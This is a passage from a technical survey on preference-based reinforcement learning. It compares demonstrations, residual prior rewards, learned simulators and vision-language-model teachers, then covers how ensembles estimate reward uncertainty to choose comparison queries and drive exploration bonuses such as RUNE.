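Demonstrations got the agent started in Montezuma's Revenge, but it reached only 9% of the expert's score. Learning from comparisons accounts for little of that gap, since the same algorithm reached only 14% with the true reward. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons beat one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

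These demonstrations took much less human time than the comparisons. The recordings ran at 15 steps per second, so the five episodes of Montezuma's Revenge took about 20 minutes to play and the five of Private Eye about 12. Labelling 6,800 comparisons takes nine hours at the rate of 750 an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume. They estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

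Performance improved significantly with only 20% of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, and scores with 50% were similar to those with the full set. For someone with an hour to spare, it is therefore worth recording one or two good episodes first. After that, spending time on comparisons is probably more useful than recording more episodes.

Agents trained on both demonstrations and comparisons still outperformed agents trained only by imitation in every game except Private Eye, and in six of the nine games they did so even with the fewest comparisons. In Private Eye, adding ordinary comparisons made an agent that had learned to imitate well perform much worse. A likely reason is that most of the compared pairs in this game were ties, so the reward model learned little and its predictions led the policy away from the expert's route.

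### Automatic labels that prefer the demonstration

The automatic labels fixed the damage in Private Eye and also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. They require no human time, and because they never record a tie, they always give a flat reward model something to learn from. They made little difference in most other games, but they reduced the score in Breakout because the expert averaged only 38 points and never used the game's best strategy of tunnelling through the side of the wall and bouncing the ball behind it.

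An automatic label also gives no information about why the demonstration is better. The reward model may learn to reward the key, or to recognise some habit of the expert's, such as how long they pause before a jump. This may be why an accurate reward model didn't help the agent of the Minecraft team that Shah and colleagues describe. The team followed the method of Ibarz and colleagues but, for lack of time, used only automatic labels. In the Atari experiments, at most 1,000 of 7,800 pairs (13%) had automatic labels, and the teacher's comparisons could correct their errors.

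The Minecraft contest also shows what agents can achieve with demonstrations and no comparisons. The team's final agent, trained by imitation alone, scored highest of all entrants at building an animal pen. The second-placed team also used only imitation, and the winners combined an imitation-trained navigation policy with hand-written rules and an image classifier. None of these three final agents learned from comparisons of its own behaviour. But even the best agents found a cave, the easiest task, far less often than people do.

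### When the expert is worse than the agent

Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert scored less than half as much as an agent trained on comparisons alone. More comparisons raised the score only when the agent had no demonstrations.

The size of the imitation margin may explain this. The imitation loss requires the expert's action to lead the others by 1, while the predicted reward in these experiments has a standard deviation of 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent would need about 22 consecutive steps with reward one standard deviation above average to gain 1. So on the recorded frames, the learned reward has to favour a better action very clearly before the policy will take it.

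Gradually removing the imitation loss during training improved performance in Enduro but lowered it in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. No single schedule suits every task, so it makes sense to use the teacher's preferences to decide when to remove the loss. If the teacher starts to prefer the agent's clips to clips from the same stage of a demonstration, the imitation loss is probably no longer useful.

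An agent that learns from demonstrations can outperform the expert who gave them. In Pong, the expert lost by 8 points on average, while the agent won by 19. But demonstrations require someone who can do the task, at least badly, using the agent's own controls.

### A rough reward that comparisons correct

A person who can't perform the task may still know where the agent should start. A robot arm that has to open a door must first reach the handle, and a reward for getting closer to the handle takes one line of code. *Residual Reward Models* adds such a prior reward $r^0$ to a learned correction $r'$, the residual:

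$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big)$$

The comparisons train only the residual, using the usual loss with $\hat r$ as the predicted reward. Early in training the residual is small, so the agent follows the prior. As comparisons come in, the residual corrects the prior.

Suppose the prior is minus the distance to the door handle in metres. In one 50-step clip, the gripper hovers 0.10 metres from the handle, and the prior sums to −5. In another, it starts further away and opens the door, averaging 0.15 metres from the handle, and the prior sums to −7.5. The prior alone gives the second clip an 8% chance of being preferred. If the teacher prefers it, the residual can reverse the order by adding 0.1 to the reward at each step of the second clip, which raises that clip's sum to −2.5 and its predicted chance of being preferred to 92%.

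The residual is limited to values between −1 and 1 at each step, so a prior on a much larger scale could overwhelm it. The method therefore shrinks large priors to a standard deviation of about 1.

An imitation reward learned from demonstrations can be kept fixed while a separate residual is trained on comparisons. On a button-pressing task with state vectors, this approach reached 100% success, while training a single reward network on demonstrations and then fine-tuning it on comparisons stalled at 20%. The fine-tuned network's gradients shrank almost to zero as soon as training switched from one loss to the other. Keeping the imitation reward fixed avoids this switch.

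### Priors for an agent that sees images

The image-based experiments used two Meta-World tasks, pressing a button and sweeping a puck into a hole. The policy received 64 by 64 pixel colour images. The residual received features from the policy's image encoder, the action and the value of the prior. A scripted teacher gave 5,000 comparisons for the button and 10,000 for the puck, and each setting had ten runs.

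| Prior | Reward per step | Uses the robot's own position | Result with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | −1 outside a corridor from the gripper to the object and on to the goal, 0 inside | Yes | Solved both tasks |
| Language model | Roughly minus the gripper's distances to the object's starting point and to the goal | Yes | Solved both tasks |
| Imitation | Output of a reward network trained on 100 demonstrations | No, image features only | Best of the three, close to training on the true reward |

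The experiments with the hand-made and language-model priors weren't strictly end to end from pixels, because both priors used the gripper's position, the object's starting position and the goal. A real robot would have to get these from calibration or a separate vision system.

An agent trained on either of these priors alone had a success rate near 0%, which their formulas explain. An agent that stands still inside the corridor is never penalised. The language model's reward is the same at every point on the straight line between the object's starting point and the goal. If those two points are 0.3 metres apart, the gripper gets −0.3 anywhere along the line, whether or not the object moves. The priors keep the arm in the right area, but the agent has to learn the rest of the task from the comparisons.

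All three priors beat an image-based version of *PEBBLE*, but the imitation prior initially had an unfair advantage because its encoder had already been trained on demonstrations. When every method started from that encoder, the hand-made and language-model priors overtook the imitation prior, though the imitation prior still learned faster. *PEBBLE* still did poorly, particularly with the puck, so a good encoder was not enough on its own.

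These tasks don't test what happens when all the early comparisons are uninformative. The scripted teacher's hidden reward gives credit for moving the gripper towards the button or around the puck, so the teacher can rank two clips that both fail. A person who cares only about the finished task might call them equal.

Ties could even cancel the prior, although the teacher in these experiments always chose a winner. If a teacher calls a tie between a clip with a prior sum of −5 and one with −10, the loss pulls the two sums together, which the residual can do only by cancelling the prior. After enough such ties, the agent would lose the guidance it needed to get past them. This follows from the loss, not from an experiment, but it suggests leaving early ties out of the residual's training data or asking the teacher to count progress towards the object.

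### How good a prior has to be

An earlier version of *Residual Reward Models* gives clearer evidence that a prior can fix an exploration problem. Its agents trained in simulation and then controlled a real arm that had to pick up a cube and carry it to a target. *PEBBLE* succeeded in 0% of attempts after both 600,000 and 800,000 training steps, while an agent with a prior succeeded in 85% and 95% respectively. The prior only rewarded the gripper for approaching the cube. Neither network took pixels as input, because cameras measured the cube's position from a printed marker. Each figure comes from three training runs with 20 attempts per run.

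Rewarding the first stage of a task also worked better than rewarding a later one in the Meta-World tests. A prior for moving the hand to the object did better than one for moving the object to the goal, which can't guide the agent until it has touched the object. When the researchers cut the number of comparisons on the button task, the agent with the hand-to-object prior kept a success rate of at least 90%, while *PEBBLE* fell below 60% at the lower numbers of comparisons. Both used state vectors rather than pixels.

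The agent can succeed with a badly wrong prior as long as the comparisons are good. When the researchers reversed the sign of a useful prior, so that it rewarded the robot for staying away, the agent still reached 100% success on a door-unlocking task from state vectors, though more slowly than *PEBBLE*. The residual receives the prior's value as an input, so it can learn that lower prior values are better. Wrong answers in 10% of the comparisons were a more serious problem, and a prior helped only slightly.

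Language models can write priors without expert help, but they make subtle mistakes. The researchers gave GPT-5 a description of each task and the simulator's source code, chose one of five candidate rewards, and never revised it. On the manipulation tasks with state vectors, these priors gave the highest success rates and the fastest learning. On the two-legged walking task, the model added up separate rewards for speed, posture and height. A robot that stands still at the right height can collect half of the maximum, and the speed term,

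$$\exp\left(-\tfrac12\left(\frac{v-1}{0.25}\right)^2\right)$$

is only 0.0003 when the speed $v$ is zero and 0.01 at a quarter of the target speed. Early in training, the agent therefore has much more to gain from standing than from a first step. This is similar to the reward pits that human encouragement produced in Montezuma's Revenge, and the comparisons have to undo it.

### Judging behaviour that never happened

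Another option is to show the teacher clips that nobody performed. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced ReQueST, which creates clips with a learned simulator. The simulator has two parts, a model of how episodes begin and a model that predicts the next observation from the current one and an action. The system then searches for the sequence of actions that makes the most useful imagined clip $\tau$:

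$$\max_\tau \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here $J$ measures how informative the clip is expected to be, and $p$ is its probability under the simulator. The weight $\lambda$ keeps the clip realistic, since a person can't judge an impossible one. The method uses four versions of $J$, which respectively favour clips with high predicted reward, low predicted reward, uncertain reward, and little resemblance to earlier clips. The teacher labels the imagined behaviour with rewards, though the method could use comparisons between clips instead.

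Searching for clips with high predicted reward finds behaviour that the reward model overrates, so the teacher can mark it down before any agent acts on it. Clips with low predicted reward let the teacher describe accidents without anyone causing them. The tests used simulated users on a navigation task with state vectors and on an image-based car-racing game. The learned reward models transferred better to new starting conditions than those of earlier methods.

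*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the method in a first-person 3D environment. The agent had to collect objects, and its simulator predicted images. Human contractors supplied all the data, including the safe exploration used to train the simulator. The resulting agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning. This is the closest of the imagined-behaviour tests to learning from pixels with human feedback, though its main aim was safety, not tasks in which random exploration fails.

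Like REED's encoder, the simulator can learn only from the situations in its training data. If those data come only from the first platform of Montezuma's Revenge, the simulator would probably produce blurred or impossible images when asked for more novel clips. The lack of coverage would then be in the simulator's training data.

Still, those data can be easier to collect than full demonstrations. A person can explore each part of the environment separately, in any order and without completing the task, and the search can join the parts together. For a task with ten stages, short recordings of each stage may be enough to generate the whole sequence. Prediction errors limit how long that sequence can be. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of a visible error, 78% of 25-step clips will have no visible errors, compared with 37% of 100-step clips.

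The exploratory data from unsupervised pre-training could also train such a simulator, which would save human effort on tasks where the agent can reach the important situations by seeking novelty alone.

### A vision-language model as the teacher

A vision-language model can compare far more clips than a person can. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, asked one to compare pairs of single images from the agent's experience. The only task-specific input was a sentence such as "minimize the distance between the cube and the hole". Each comparison took two queries:

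1. The model describes both images and discusses how well each one achieves the goal.
2. The model reads its own analysis and answers that the first image is better, that the second is better, or that it sees no difference.

The system uses *PEBBLE* as its underlying algorithm. It discards the pairs with no visible difference and trains an image-based reward model on the rest. The policy learns from state vectors rather than pixels.

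The agents did at least as well as agents whose comparisons came from the true, hand-written reward on six of seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, straightening a rope and carrying a glass of water. They did worse only at folding a cloth. They did better at sweeping a cube into a hole, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the hand-written reward was at fault there, because it also rewarded the robot for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

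A single image can't show speed or direction, so the method only suits tasks where one image shows how well the agent is doing. Skipping the written analysis lowered success on three of the four tasks tested.

### Cheap labels when every image shows failure

Even if an agent never succeeds, comparisons can be informative, because one failure may be closer to success than another. On the drawer task, for example, Wang and colleagues asked the vision-language model to score single images from 0 to 1. Most of the scores were 0, and the reward model learned to predict 0 throughout. Comparisons on the same task produced a useful reward.

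The failures have to differ visibly, though. The model's answers became less accurate, and "no difference" more common, as the two images became more alike in their progress towards the goal. The model was therefore least reliable on the kind of pairs that a stalled agent produces.

For the Meta-World tasks, the researchers made the robot transparent so that the model would focus on the object, but this makes early images even more alike. Until the robot moves the cube, every image in an episode shows the same cube in the same place. Comparing these images can't provide a reward for moving the arm closer to the cube, so the agent has to make first contact by exploring.

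More labels can help if successes are rare but not absent. Suppose one pair in 512 is informative, and the model wrongly picks a winner at random in 5% of the others. In 5,000 pairs there are about 10 informative answers and 250 random ones. The random answers partly cancel, leaving an imbalance of about $\sqrt{250}$, or 16, which is larger than the 10 informative answers. In 500,000 pairs there are about 977 informative answers, and the 25,000 random ones leave an imbalance of only about 158. This calculation treats all the answers as votes on one question, but it shows how a large number of labels can reveal a difference that a few thousand would not.

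Collecting more labels compensates for labelling mistakes only if the mistakes are random. If the labelling model consistently prefers brighter images or a certain robot pose, more labels make the reward model more confident in the same error. And if no image shows any progress, half a million comparisons contain no more information about the task than five hundred.

The later methods *VLM-AR3L* and *CoRe* also rely on a machine teacher. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* adds a second teacher for selected pairs, which offers some protection against consistent errors. The 2024 experiments used Gemini Pro and GPT-4V. Today's models probably label more accurately, but more accurate labels don't make the agent try new behaviour.

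### Which kind of help to use

| Source of help | Human effort | What limits performance | Dependence on the first policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12 to 84 minutes of play per Atari game, plus up to nine hours of comparisons | Poor demonstrations can hold the agent back, but it can surpass the expert | Low, because imitation replaces the random policy |
| Prior reward | A few lines of code or 100 demonstrations, plus thousands of comparisons | The quality of the comparisons, if the residual can outweigh the prior | Moderate, because the agent must find whatever the prior leaves out |
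| Learned simulator | Exploration data, plus labels for imagined clips | The accuracy of the simulator | Low if people collect the data, high if the agent does |
| Vision-language model | One sentence, plus checks of its labels | What the model can judge from images | High, because it only compares what the agent has done |

For an agent that learns from pixels, the evidence is strongest for demonstrations, because both networks took images as input and the agent failed at the same games without demonstrations. They are the natural first choice when a person can control the agent. When nobody can, a prior reward for the first stage of the task is the easiest option to try, if some measurement of the robot's position is available. A learned simulator takes more work and makes most sense where mistakes are dangerous or expensive.

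A machine teacher works best when combined with demonstrations or a prior. Once these have produced a mix of successes and near misses, the machine teacher could do much of the nine hours of comparing. A person should first label a few dozen of the same pairs, including several near misses, to check that the person and the machine agree on more than the easy cases.

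## Measuring what the reward model does not know and choosing comparisons by it

An agent records far more behaviour than a teacher can compare, so the system has to choose which pairs of clips to show. The natural choice is the pairs the reward model is most uncertain about, but, as with exploration bonuses, it matters whether that uncertainty comes from a lack of data or from noise.

A reward model may predict that the teacher is equally likely to prefer either of two clips because it has never trained on anything like them, or because the teacher's answers to such pairs are noisy. Answers can be noisy because the clips are about equally good or because the teacher sometimes presses the wrong key. Only the lack of similar training data is a good reason to ask the teacher about the pair. A single network's prediction of 0.5 doesn't distinguish these cases, so most methods train several networks.

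### Building an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same set of comparisons. Each member starts from its own random weights and can also train on its own random sample of the comparisons. The members' predictions are similar where the labels tightly constrain them and differ elsewhere because they still depend on the initial weights.

Christiano and colleagues used three members. Each trained on a sample as large as the full set of comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared several times and others not at all. The chance that a particular one of $n$ comparisons is missing from such a sample is

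$$\left(1-\tfrac1n\right)^n \approx \tfrac1e \approx 0.37$$

If only one comparison shows that taking the key is good, there is a 70% chance that one or two of the three members train on it and the rest don't, which should make them disagree about the key. If ten comparisons show it, a given member has only a 0.005% chance of missing all ten. Resampling therefore produces disagreement mainly where there are few relevant comparisons.

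The usual measure of disagreement is the variance of the predicted preferences. If member $i$ of $M$ gives the first clip a probability $\hat P_i$ of winning, and $\bar P$ is the average of these probabilities, the disagreement is

$$u(\sigma^1,\sigma^2)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\hat P_i-\bar P\right)^2$$

Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed the teacher those for which the ensemble's predictions had the highest variance. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) uses a vote-counting version of this measure, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of ensemble members that rate the first clip higher.

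### What breaks the estimate

Ensemble members can seem to disagree when their rewards differ only in scale. Suppose two members rank every pair of clips in the same order, but for one pair the first predicts a gap of 0.5 between the summed rewards and the second predicts a gap of 3. Their predicted preferences are then 0.62 and 0.95. Christiano and colleagues normalised each member's rewards separately before averaging them, so that a member with large outputs couldn't dominate the average. In a stalled run, normalising magnifies leftover noise, so the spread of the normalised rewards across members can be large even for clips that are practically identical.

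Three members also give only a rough estimate of the spread in their predictions. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the standard error of a variance computed from three values is as large as the variance itself. With ten values it is still 47% of the variance. A system that picks the highest of many such estimates will often pick pairs whose estimated spread is high by chance. Counting votes is even coarser, because with three members $p(1-p)$ can only be 0 or 0.22, so every split vote gets the same score.

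Ensemble members can also be wrong together on unfamiliar images. If every prediction were a coin toss, three members would agree on the winner for a quarter of all pairs, and ten members for one pair in 512. Adding members reduces this chance agreement but not the errors that come from what they share. For example, if a penalty on large outputs pulls every member's prediction towards zero in a room that none has trained on, the spread is small and the room looks well understood.

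With images, the encoder accounts for most of the computation, so there is a strong incentive to share it among the ensemble members. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives all the members one common network and a separate last layer each. By the paper's formula, $M$ members then take $1+(M-1)/L$ times as much computation as one network with $L$ layers, instead of $M$ times. For a six-layer image network like the Atari reward model of Christiano and colleagues, three members would take 1.33 times as much computation as one.

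When ensemble members share an encoder, their disagreement doesn't measure uncertainty about details the encoder leaves out. If $f(o)$ is the shared encoding of image $o$, member $i$ predicts $\hat r_i(o)=w_i\cdot f(o)$. When the encoder gives the same output for a room with the key and a room without it, every member must give both rooms the same reward. The members then agree that the key makes no difference, though none of them has learned anything about it. Two or three separate encoders, each with several separate last layers, would be a reasonable compromise.

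A simple test of an uncertainty estimate is to split randomly drawn held-out pairs in half by spread. The reward model should make clearly more errors on the half with the higher spread. If it doesn't, choosing comparisons by that spread is no better than choosing them at random and takes more computation.

### Estimates from a single network

Dropout, a common way to prevent overfitting, switches off a random part of a network's units at each training step. If dropout stays on during prediction, each pass through the network gives a slightly different reward, and the variation between passes can be used to estimate uncertainty in place of the spread of an ensemble. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* supports both ensembles and dropout. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari reward model with half of its units switched off at each step, so the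 dropout estimate would have required no extra training.

A Bayesian last layer keeps the encoder fixed and calculates a whole range of plausible final weights instead of a single set. If $\Delta f$ is the difference between the summed encodings of two clips, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the plausible weights, the variance of the predicted gap is

$$\Delta f^{\top}\,\Sigma\,\Delta f$$

Labels shrink $\Sigma$ in the directions they constrain, so a pair that differs in an untested feature gets a high variance. This estimate takes little compute, but it has the same limitation as a shared encoder, because $\Delta f$ is zero whenever the encoder does not capture the difference.

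There is little evidence from images. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* presents a method from the same Bayesian family, but its image test used recorded behaviour, so it can't show how well such an uncertainty estimate works for an agent that has to explore for itself.

### Rules for choosing a pair

Uniform choice draws pairs at random and needs no uncertainty estimate. The disagreement rule picks the pairs with the highest variance $u$. The entropy rule picks those whose predicted preference is closest to even odds, by maximising

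$$\mathcal H(P)=-P\log P-(1-P)\log(1-P)$$

This works with a single network, but it makes no distinction between ignorance and noise. Information gain does, by subtracting the uncertainty that each member would still have if its own predictions were correct:

$$\mathcal H(\bar P)-\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathcal H(\hat P_i)$$

Suppose an ensemble of three reward models has trained on many ties from the first platform of Montezuma's Revenge and a few comparisons involving falls. The system can show the teacher one of three pairs.

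| Pair | Members' predictions | Disagreement | Entropy of the average | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary clips from the first platform | 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.0003 | 0.693 | 0.001 |
| A clip from a new platform and one from the first | 0.30, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.097 | 0.573 | 0.258 |
| A safe landing and a fall | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.098 | 0.002 |

The entropy rule selects the pair of ordinary clips. The teacher judges them equal, as the reward model predicted, so the label changes the model very little. Disagreement and information gain both select the comparison involving the new platform, where either answer would correct at least one ensemble member.

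None of these scores measures what the answer is worth to the agent. That is the expected value of information, the improvement in the agent's behaviour that an answer should bring. Write $V_D(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ given the comparisons $D$, and $y$ for the answer to the new question:

$$\mathbb E_y\left[\max_\pi V_{D\cup\{y\}}(\pi)\right]-\max_\pi V_D(\pi)$$

Christiano and colleagues call this the ideal rule, but Lee and colleagues explain in *PEBBLE* that nobody can compute it exactly because it requires averaging over everything the updated policy might do. Even a crude version would require training a policy for each possible answer to each candidate. With 500 candidates and two possible answers to each, one round of questions would require 1,000 training runs.

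### How the rules have performed

Christiano and colleagues compared choosing comparisons by disagreement with choosing them uniformly at random, on robot tasks and Atari games. The policy and the reward model saw pixels only in the Atari games. They used 700 scripted comparisons and five runs for each robot task, and 5,500 comparisons and three runs for each game. Choosing by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks.

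Ibarz and colleagues tried the same ensemble method on Atari, again with pixels as input to both networks. They found that it did no better than uniform choice and slowed the reward model's updates, so they chose all their clips at random. The method is slow because three image networks must each process 250,000 frames to pick 500 pairs from 5,000 candidates.

The results from state vectors are more favourable. In *PEBBLE*, disagreement and entropy both beat uniform choice on the four-legged walking task, over ten runs with 1,400 scripted comparisons. They did no better than uniform choice on the two-legged walker or the cheetah. On the manipulation tasks, the choice of rule made little difference for closing a drawer or opening a window, but the uncertainty-based rules generally did better on the harder tasks.

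Metcalf and colleagues used disagreement in all their experiments because it reliably led to better policies than the other rules in *B-Pref*. Some of those experiments had image-based reward models, but every method used the same rule, so they don't show whether disagreement helps with images.

The gains in newer work are also small. *LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for agents with several objectives, tested the entropy rule against uniform choice with the number of comparisons fixed. The entropy rule gave a modest improvement, but the amount of behaviour in each clip mattered much more than which clips the teacher saw. The simulated cheetah in *LEMUR* normally supplies a state vector, not images. Christiano and colleagues had also found that longer clips improved the reward model more per comparison, though less per frame. People needed a while to understand even a very short clip,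 so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

When learning from pixels, it therefore makes sense to start by choosing comparisons uniformly at random and to tune the clip length first. The two direct tests from pixels are old and used ensembles of only three reward models, so a better estimate of uncertainty could still help. But no later work shows a large gain from using ensemble disagreement to choose comparisons with images.

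### The most uncertain pairs can be the hardest to judge

Disagreement reflects more than what the reward model does not know. *S-EPOA* (2024) gives an approximate proof that if the members' errors are equally large for all clips, their disagreement rises as the true gap between two clips shrinks. This happens because the preference formula is steepest near even odds.

Suppose three ensemble members estimate the reward gap between two equally good clips as −1, 0 and 1. Their predicted preferences are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, with a variance of 0.036. For a pair with a true gap of 3, the same errors give estimates of 2, 3 and 4, predicted preferences of 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98, and a variance of 0.0018. The gap estimates are equally uncertain for both pairs, but the variance score is about 20 times higher for the close pair. Scoring by information gain instead reduces the ratio to about 5.

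Most tests of these rules used scripted teachers, which rank close pairs easily, so the results probably overstate how well the rules would work with people.

Choosing pairs by disagreement also distorts the share of ties, which is otherwise the easiest sign of poor coverage to measure. If the rule favours close pairs, the share can rise even when the agent's behaviour is varied. Measuring it only on pairs chosen at random, perhaps one in five each round, keeps it meaningful.

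Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, point out a related problem: a clip in which the robot hardly moves can have a high uncertainty score and still teach little about the task. Their selection rule ignores the reward model and looks for visible movement instead:

1. The system draws random pairs from the replay buffer.
2. For each clip, it estimates how densely the positions of the robot's gripper cluster together. A gripper that stays in one place gives a high density.
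3. It adds up the densities over both clips, takes the inverse as a motion score, and keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest score:

$$m=\frac{1}{\sum_{p\in\sigma^0}\hat f_{\sigma^0}(p)+\sum_{p\in\sigma^1}\hat f_{\sigma^1}(p)}$$

4. It finds the main direction of movement $v$ in each clip by principal component analysis, and shows the teacher the pairs with the lowest $v^0\cdot v^1$.

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a reimplementation of the last step could assign opposite directions to two clips that move the same way. Orienting each component from the gripper's first position to its last would prevent this.

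On six Meta-World tasks with a scripted teacher and five runs each, the full method raised the average success rate of *PEBBLE* from 53% to 86%. The method also adds a new exploration bonus, so the selection rule accounts for only part of that gain. The bonus and the selection rule each beat *PEBBLE* when used alone, and the selection rule mattered most for locking a door. Neither network took pixels as input. Since a scripted teacher has no difficulty with motionless clips, the benefit in these tests must have come from what the clips contained, and it might be larger with a human teacher.

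The rule could carry over to training from pixels, because a real arm can calculate its gripper's position from its joints even when both networks receive only images. But it rewards movement even when the arm makes no progress, so an arm that waves about in different directions without touching the object scores very well. The rule also does not protect against wrong labels. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the labels wrong, performance dropped sharply on both tasks they tested.

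### Questions about behaviour the agent has left behind

A question can be easy to answer and informative about the reward without helping the agent. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this explains much of the poor record of sophisticated selection rules. They trained *PEBBLE* to cross a square map to a goal and plotted the clips it chose. Whether the clips were chosen uniformly or by disagreement, they typically lay outside the area that the current policy visited, so the answers improved the reward model in places where the agent no longer went.

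A long replay buffer makes this almost inevitable. Suppose it holds 1,000 episodes, and only the latest 30 resemble what the agent does now. If the system draws both clips at random, about 6% of pairs contain at least one recent clip, and fewer than one in 1,000 contain two.

Hu and colleagues' method, QPA, draws its questions only from the most recent episodes, which requires a very small code change. It also trains the policy on a mixture of recent steps and steps from the whole buffer, so that the agent practises where the reward model has just improved. The agent learned faster with QPA than with the standard rules on the map and on simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks. Performance on the locomotion tasks fell when the researchers instead drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole buffer, hoping to find better behaviour there.

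QPA's results were less encouraging in the experiments of Ni and colleagues, where it averaged 53% success, the same as *PEBBLE*. It succeeded more often than *PEBBLE* at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) but less often at closing a window (26% against 60%). None of these experiments used images.

When an agent has stalled, asking the teacher only about recent behaviour can be a mistake. If the agent has settled at the left edge of the first platform, its latest clips all show it there, and comparisons between them are ties. The only clip in which it reached a ladder may date from unsupervised pre-training, thousands of episodes ago. It makes sense to draw clips from the whole buffer while most recent pairs are ties, and to shift towards recent clips once the teacher can tell them apart. No experiment has tested this schedule from pixels.

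### Asking what would change the best policy

*OPRIDE* comes closer to choosing comparisons by their expected value of information. It works offline, on a fixed set of recorded behaviour, and tries to learn about the best policy rather than about the reward everywhere. The reward model may be very uncertain about which of two kinds of failure is worse, but the answer rarely changes what the agent should do.

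After each answer, the method trains several reward models on resampled comparisons and a value function for each, which estimates future reward. It then looks for the two trajectories $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ on which a pair of value functions $V_i$ and $V_j$ differ most:

$$\left|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\right|$$

If $V_i$ gives the two trajectories 8 and 3 while $V_j$ gives them 2 and 5, the score is 8, because the first trajectory is ahead by 5 under $V_i$ and behind by 3 under $V_j$. If $V_j$ gives them 2 and −3 instead, the score is 0, because the first trajectory is ahead by 5 under both functions, even though $V_j$ gives both trajectories lower values than $V_i$ does.

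Yang and colleagues tested the rule on robotic manipulation without images, using only ten comparisons per task and five runs. The table shows normalised scores. The methods in all three columns limit the damage from overestimated rewards by lowering the discount factor where the value estimates vary most.

| Task | Random choice | Disagreement | *OPRIDE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
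| Button press (wall) | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| Door close | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| Faucet close | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| Peg insertion | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Reach | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| Sweep | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |
| Average | 58.1 | 56.8 | 83.5 |

Choosing comparisons by disagreement did slightly worse on average than choosing them at random, while choosing by value did far better on peg insertion and sweeping. So the choice of comparisons can still matter.

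The recorded data made these gains possible. About 5% of it came from a noisy version of a script that performs the task. If the rest were equally bad, 9.5% of random pairs would be informative, and ten random questions would include no informative pair 37% of the time. In such a case, a good rule for choosing pairs can improve a lot on random choice. With images, training a set of value functions after every answer would be slow, but a run could train them once per round instead.

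### What selection cannot supply

A selection rule can only choose from the clips in the buffer. With ten candidate pairs for every pair shown, even a perfect rule can raise the share of informative pairs by at most a factor of ten. In the earlier example of an event that takes ten correct choices, that would raise the share from one in 500 to about ten in 500. If the event took twenty correct choices, the candidates would almost never include an informative pair.

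The scores also become less useful when a run stalls. Once a reward model has trained on little except ties, it gives nearly every pair even odds, so the entropy rule rates them all about equally. The ensemble members' remaining disagreement comes mostly from their random starting weights. If no clip shows the agent taking the key, no score can select one for the teacher. An uncertainty estimate can then help only if it changes where the agent goes, for example by adding the ensemble's disagreement to the agent's reward.

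## Paying the agent to visit states where the predicted reward is uncertain

Most of these systems already train an ensemble of reward models, so an exploration bonus based on disagreement among their predictions needs no extra networks. Liang and colleagues proposed such a bonus in their method RUNE. The agent earns extra reward in states where the models' predictions differ. The teacher sees some of the clips from those states, and the teacher's answers should then bring the predictions closer together. The bonus should mainly favor states whose reward is still uncertain after the comparisons, while a novelty bonus favors any state the agent hasn't seen.

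### How RUNE computes the bonus

Suppose $N$ reward models each predict a reward $\hat r_i(s_t,a_t)$ for the same state and action. RUNE trains the policy on their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation:

$$r^{\text{total}}_t = \bar r(s_t,a_t) + \beta_t\,\sigma_r(s_t,a_t), \qquad \sigma_r = \sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat r_i-\bar r\right)^2}$$

The weight shrinks during training on the same schedule as RE3's, $\beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t$.

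The main version of RUNE builds on *PEBBLE* and works as follows:

1. The agent explores for 9,000 steps to maximise state entropy alone.
2. The system picks pairs of clips by disagreement, the teacher compares them, and three reward models train on the answers. A tanh function at the end of each network keeps its predictions between −1 and 1.
3. The system passes every step in the replay buffer through all three models again and stores the new mean and the new standard deviation.
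4. The policy trains on the stored values, with a slightly smaller $\beta_t$ at each step, until the next round of comparisons.

The reward models don't change between rounds of feedback, so the stored bonus for a given state and action stays the same however often the agent returns. Only new comparisons or the falling weight on the bonus can reduce what the agent receives, unlike with novelty bonuses that fade as a state becomes familiar. The agent can therefore return to one uncertain state for thousands of steps, which helps if the teacher then sees clips from it but otherwise wastes time.

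The table compares a state on which three models agree with one on which they don't, using Liang and colleagues' starting weight of 0.05.

| State | Three predictions | Mean | Standard deviation | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Uncertain | −0.6, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.455 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

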